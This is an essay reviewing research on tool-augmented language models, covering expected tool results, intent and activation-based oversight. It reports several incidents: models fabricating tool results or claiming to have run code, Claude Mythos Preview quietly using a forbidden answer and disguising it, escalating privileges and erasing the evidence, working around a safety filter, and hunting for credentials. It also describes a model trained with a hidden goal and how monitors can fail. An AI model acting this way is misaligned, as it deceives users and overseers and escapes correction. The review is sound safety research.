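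In an earlier study covering both remembered facts and calculations, *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models each question twice, telling them to use only their memory, then only tools. They counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The conflict rate ranged from 14.1% for GPT-4o to 83.2% for Groq-LLaMA-3 8B, and was highest for maths and science.

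"Memory" is a misleading word for the model's answers to maths problems without tools, because it mostly has to calculate them. The model gave its two answers in response to separate prompts, so these conflicts don't measure what it expected a tool to return. Many of the conflicts may come from poor tool use. Groq-LLaMA-3 8B was correct only without tools on 38.1% of all questions, and only with tools on 1.2%.

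The researchers then showed the models both answers and asked them to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o chose the answer from memory in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool-based answer was right, and made the opposite mistake in 41.7% of the cases where only its memory was right. It was only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct source.

These studies can't establish that models trust tools about facts but trust themselves about calculations, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The maths models had been trained with reinforcement learning to combine reasoning with code, and they had often written out an argument for their own answer. The models in MemToC had only their memory, with no written argument, to weigh against the tool's result.

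### Results for code that never ran

Sometimes a model reports a result for code that nobody has executed. There is no tool output, so the model must have produced the value itself.

Anthropic tested whether models invent tool results, using 500 prompts that requested tasks such as executing code, reading a file or querying a database, with no suitable tool connected. Earlier Claude models frequently wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result. Mythos Preview consistently responded that it lacked the tool, and offered alternatives such as a command for the user to run. The researchers had picked prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to invent things, so that model's rate on this test overstates how often it does so in ordinary use.

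Transluce, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. Halstead and Westover describe a request that gives o3-mini some code, asks for its result and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that the model's written reasoning in response to such requests often reveals intentional deception. If they are right, the model doesn't believe the code would return the number it reports, so that number is not the result it expects.

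Users have also complained about invented results from agents that do have tools. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent web page, collects bug reports about Anthropic's coding agent. One report describes the model making up output after some of the commands in a batch had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. Bug reports don't show how common this is, but the case suggests that the model can invent a result when it reaches a point where one normally comes next.

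Inventing a result may take very little foresight. Models have seen many commands followed by their output, and "all tests passed" is a plausible continuation whatever the code does. A specific number is stronger evidence of prediction. If a model claimed that the letter-counting script had printed 13 without having run it, the model would almost certainly have done the calculation. But, as with an answer to a direct question, it could have done the calculation only when it wrote the number, after finishing the script.

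Researchers could learn more by running the code afterwards and comparing the real output with the invented one. This would be especially informative when the script has a bug, as in the off-by-one example, which outputs 8 instead of the intended 13.

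## Would an expected result reveal what the model intends?

In the off-by-one example, a researcher who found 13 in the model's activations would learn what the script was for, even though it was about to print 8. This suggests a way to oversee agents that leave their calculations to outside software. If the model decides what to run by looking ahead to a result, that result should be somewhere in its activations, where an overseer could read it before the code runs. The argument needs five premises:

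1. The model holds an expected result when it completes the tool call.
2. An observer can read that result without already knowing it.
3. The result includes the consequences that matter.
4. The result matches what the model is aiming at.
5. All of this stays true after further training.

No published work seems to defend exactly this argument for models that use tools, but Anthropic comes close. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a method for turning activations into text, states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Anthropic's system cards use such methods to support claims about what a model believed while working as an agent.

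One practical objection is that tools that read activations may not help to predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* and found no benefit. Another objection is that a model could expect a result without wanting it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats a principle that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman: agents don't have to intend all the side effects they expect.

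### When is a result intended?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this principle into a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose an agent takes an action *a*, which causes an outcome *o*. The agent intended *o* if some alternative action *a′* would have served it as well as *a*, had *a′* also been certain to cause *o*.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended. When an agent has several reasons and none would be enough alone, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that together pass the test.

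By this test, a model that runs the letter-counting script intends to get the correct total, not 13 specifically. It would have no reason to run the script if it already had the correct total, whether that total was 13 or 14.

Ward and colleagues also have a version of the test that doesn't require access to activations. It changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the model acts differently. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

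The test can mislead, because adding a sentence to the prompt may change more than one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user also claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make explosives. But the added sentence may have made it recognise what the text was about, or shifted its balance between helping and avoiding harm.

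### Three cases

The first two cases below are invented, and in both the agent's expectation differs from its aim. The third happened to Claude Mythos Preview, and the model's expectation is inferred from what it was doing.

| What the agent does | What it expects | What it is aiming at | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder to repair a build | A working build and the loss of some notes | A working build | Both |
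| Searches the web for a release date | Some date | The correct date | The search finds the date |
| Searches a database while debugging | Records that help with debugging | A fix for the problem | A forbidden answer appears too |

In the first case, a user asks an agent to repair a program that no longer builds. A folder called `output` contains the user's notes and outdated files that block the build, and the agent has seen both. The agent runs `rm -rf output` to delete the folder, then `make` to rebuild the program. It expects to delete both the outdated files and the notes, but by the test above it intends to delete only the outdated files. If `make` were guaranteed to clear the outdated files by itself, running it alone would work just as well, but if `make` were guaranteed to delete only the notes, the build would still fail.

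A complete list of the agent's expectations would include both deletions but wouldn't show which one it intended. The tool's output would show neither deletion, because `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. A probe could therefore predict the output perfectly without detecting the loss of the notes.

But an overseer who wants to protect the notes only needs to know that the agent expects to delete them, not whether it intends to. The law sometimes treats expected effects similarly. Ward and colleagues note that "indirect intent" includes side effects that are almost certain.

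In the second case, the agent searches because it doesn't know the answer, so there is no particular date for an observer to find. An agent can even expect the opposite of its goal. When Ge and colleagues' agents run a script to reproduce a bug, they predict that it will fail, although they are working towards a program that passes. Ward and colleagues' account allows for this, because it requires an agent to believe only that its action can cause the intended outcome, not that it probably will.

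The third case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so the answer wouldn't look suspiciously exact.

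The researchers found no concerning features active when the model wrote the search. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The absence of a feature is weak evidence, because the method captures only part of the information in the activations, but the timing suggests that the model found the answer by accident and then decided to exploit it. If so, an overseer who checked the activations when the model wrote the search would have found no intention to cheat, because the model hadn't formed one yet.

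The third and fourth premises also conflict when a bug goes unnoticed. In the off-by-one example, the intended result is 13 but the code outputs 8, so a researcher who can read only one number has to know whether it is the intended result or the actual output.

### What an observer can read instead

When the exact output is unavailable, an observer may still be able to tell what kind of action the model will take. In the search case, a probe may detect that the model needs a tool, as in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies whether models choose a tool call before they write the reasoning that seems to justify it.

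Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied whether a model's activations reveal which tool it is about to choose. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the end of two or three requests that call for it, then matched new requests to the closest average. They also subtracted one tool's average from a target tool's and added the difference to the model's activations. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without the change, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time.

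The readings may partly reflect the topic of the request, because a separate text model given only the request identified the right tool about as well. However, when all the tools concerned airline bookings, adding the difference still switched 52% of calls in one model and 44% in another, so the activations contain more than the topic. The method couldn't separate tools with nearly the same purpose, such as `send_email` and `send_message`, and attempts to control the values passed to a tool failed.

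That last limit matters most for coding agents. An agent may use the same Python tool to count letters or to delete a folder, so an observer who can read only which tool it chose learns very little about the consequences.

### Working towards a target

The best evidence that a model can choose a target and then work towards it comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line.

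Those features affected the words in between. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words in the line to lead up to "habit". They also added features for other words in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the target changed the steps towards it.

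The method doesn't always find a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a similar experiment, the model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4, but the true value is about 0.76. The graph indicated that the model had divided the suggested answer by 5, and when the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's working changed to reach the new number. The 4 in its activations was therefore the answer it was working toward, not a prediction of what the calculation would give.

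In another version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, which suggests that the model guessed. A model can therefore report a tool result without any real expectation of what the tool would return.

Neither experiment involved a real tool call. The model writes the last word of a poem, so it has to work towards that word, but the interpreter supplies the output of a script. The letter-counting loop doesn't depend on the total being 13. While writing the script, the model is more likely working towards code that adds up the right lengths, which it can do without knowing the total.

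### Activations during destructive actions

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview applies similar methods to agents carrying out tasks. Anthropic's researchers examined cases where the model, usually an earlier version, took destructive or unauthorised actions. They looked at active features and used an activation verbalizer, which describes a vector of activations in ordinary language.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have by putting the code into a configuration file, and it made the code remove itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the removal, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

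The expected result under both explanations is that the inserted code disappears, so reading that result would not have helped the researchers choose between them. Their evidence for a cover-up came from separate information about concealment in the activations.

Such evidence can be hard to interpret. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model left a place for the user to add the flag later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong.

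In one training task, a user asked the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that researchers had labelled as guilt over moral wrongdoing became active. An overseer who saw only that feature, and not the user's request, might suspect sabotage.

When the model needed credentials to sign a code change, it searched for them in the memory of a running program. Features for security risks were active, and the verbalizer's descriptions included the word "longshot". If that's accurate, the model was trying to get the credentials but didn't expect to succeed. The researchers found signs that it recognised the risk, but no clear evidence that it knew the search was wrong. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes a stronger claim, that while that model is taking reckless or destructive actions, it is aware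 that they cross a line.

To find out why models take destructive actions, the researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue while they changed its activations. Pushing the activations towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Pushing them towards frustration, paranoia or careful thinking had the opposite effect. This suggests that some destructive actions come from too little deliberation rather than a destructive goal, in which case an overseer looking for such a goal would find none.

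Recognising danger can also affect behaviour in opposite ways. In the credentials case, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, often because it refused the task. Weakening the feature also made it search less, because it then approached the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderately strengthening such a feature made the bad action more likely, while strengthening it further led to refusals. So knowing that the model recognises a danger doesn't show whether it will go ahead.

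### Do these readings help predict behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on thousands of ordinary model responses. Their software looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B read a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. Of 30 responses, 26 gave the wrong range, but only 1 of 30 did after the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

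A second model, the predictor, then had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. The predictor always saw the conversation. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools to read the first model's activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in text; or a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into features. These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

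| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder stated this link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

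In one failure, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool to look up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, so the predictor's answer was that the default didn't matter.

In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for Anthropic's system cards. A claim that the model saw its workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it thought the workaround was wrong. Their results give little reason to trust readings on such questions. They also point out that researchers often take readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.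 They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

A reading may also add little to what people could guess without it. Karvonen and colleagues described to two older Claude models a case where a model had misreported a tool's result, much like the Opus 4.6 episode with 491 and 492, and asked for possible causes. In all ten attempts, both models' first guess was that the model had trusted its own calculation over the tool's. A reading can still help check whether a plausible guess is right, but the tools showed no benefit for that here.

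The test was limited because most of the behaviours were simple and the predictors could only read activations, not change them. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers uncover secrets that others had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such secrets stand out because they appear nowhere in the prompt. By that reasoning, an expected output such as 13, which isn't in the script, may be easier to find than the model's reason for running the script. The negative result is therefore a bigger problem for the fourth premise than for the second.

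But the second premise has problems too. A probe for program values finds only what its designers trained it to find, and few would train one in advance for lost notes. Methods that produce text avoid this restriction, but the text may be wrong. Researchers usually judge a natural language autoencoder partly by how accurately its descriptions allow the original activations to be reconstructed. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder that started out with implausible descriptions did nearly as well on this measure, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

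### Would the readings survive further training?

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for keeping an expected result in its activations, because the interpreter will supply the real one. Training can also change what a feature does. Anthropic found that how individual features affected Mythos Preview's behaviour often changed during post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Researchers would therefore need to recheck a reading on each new version.

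More encouraging evidence comes from a model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal and that Lindsey and colleagues later examined. The goal was to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so it didn't reveal its goal when asked. Yet a feature for the biases was active in all 100 conversations the researchers tried, compared with only 1 of 100 when the same text wasn't formatted as a conversation.

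The feature and others like it influenced the model's behaviour. One of the biases favoured poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself, and suppressing the features lowered the probability of the model beginning such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. Another bias favoured recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, but there most of the influence came from elsewhere in the network. The goal was readable in both cases, but the model seems to have recommended chocolate mainly out of habit.

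The penalty in that experiment applied to what the model wrote, not to what researchers could read in its activations. Anthropic states that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. If developers penalised a model whenever a reading of its activations looked bad, it might learn either to behave better or to do the same things without producing that reading.
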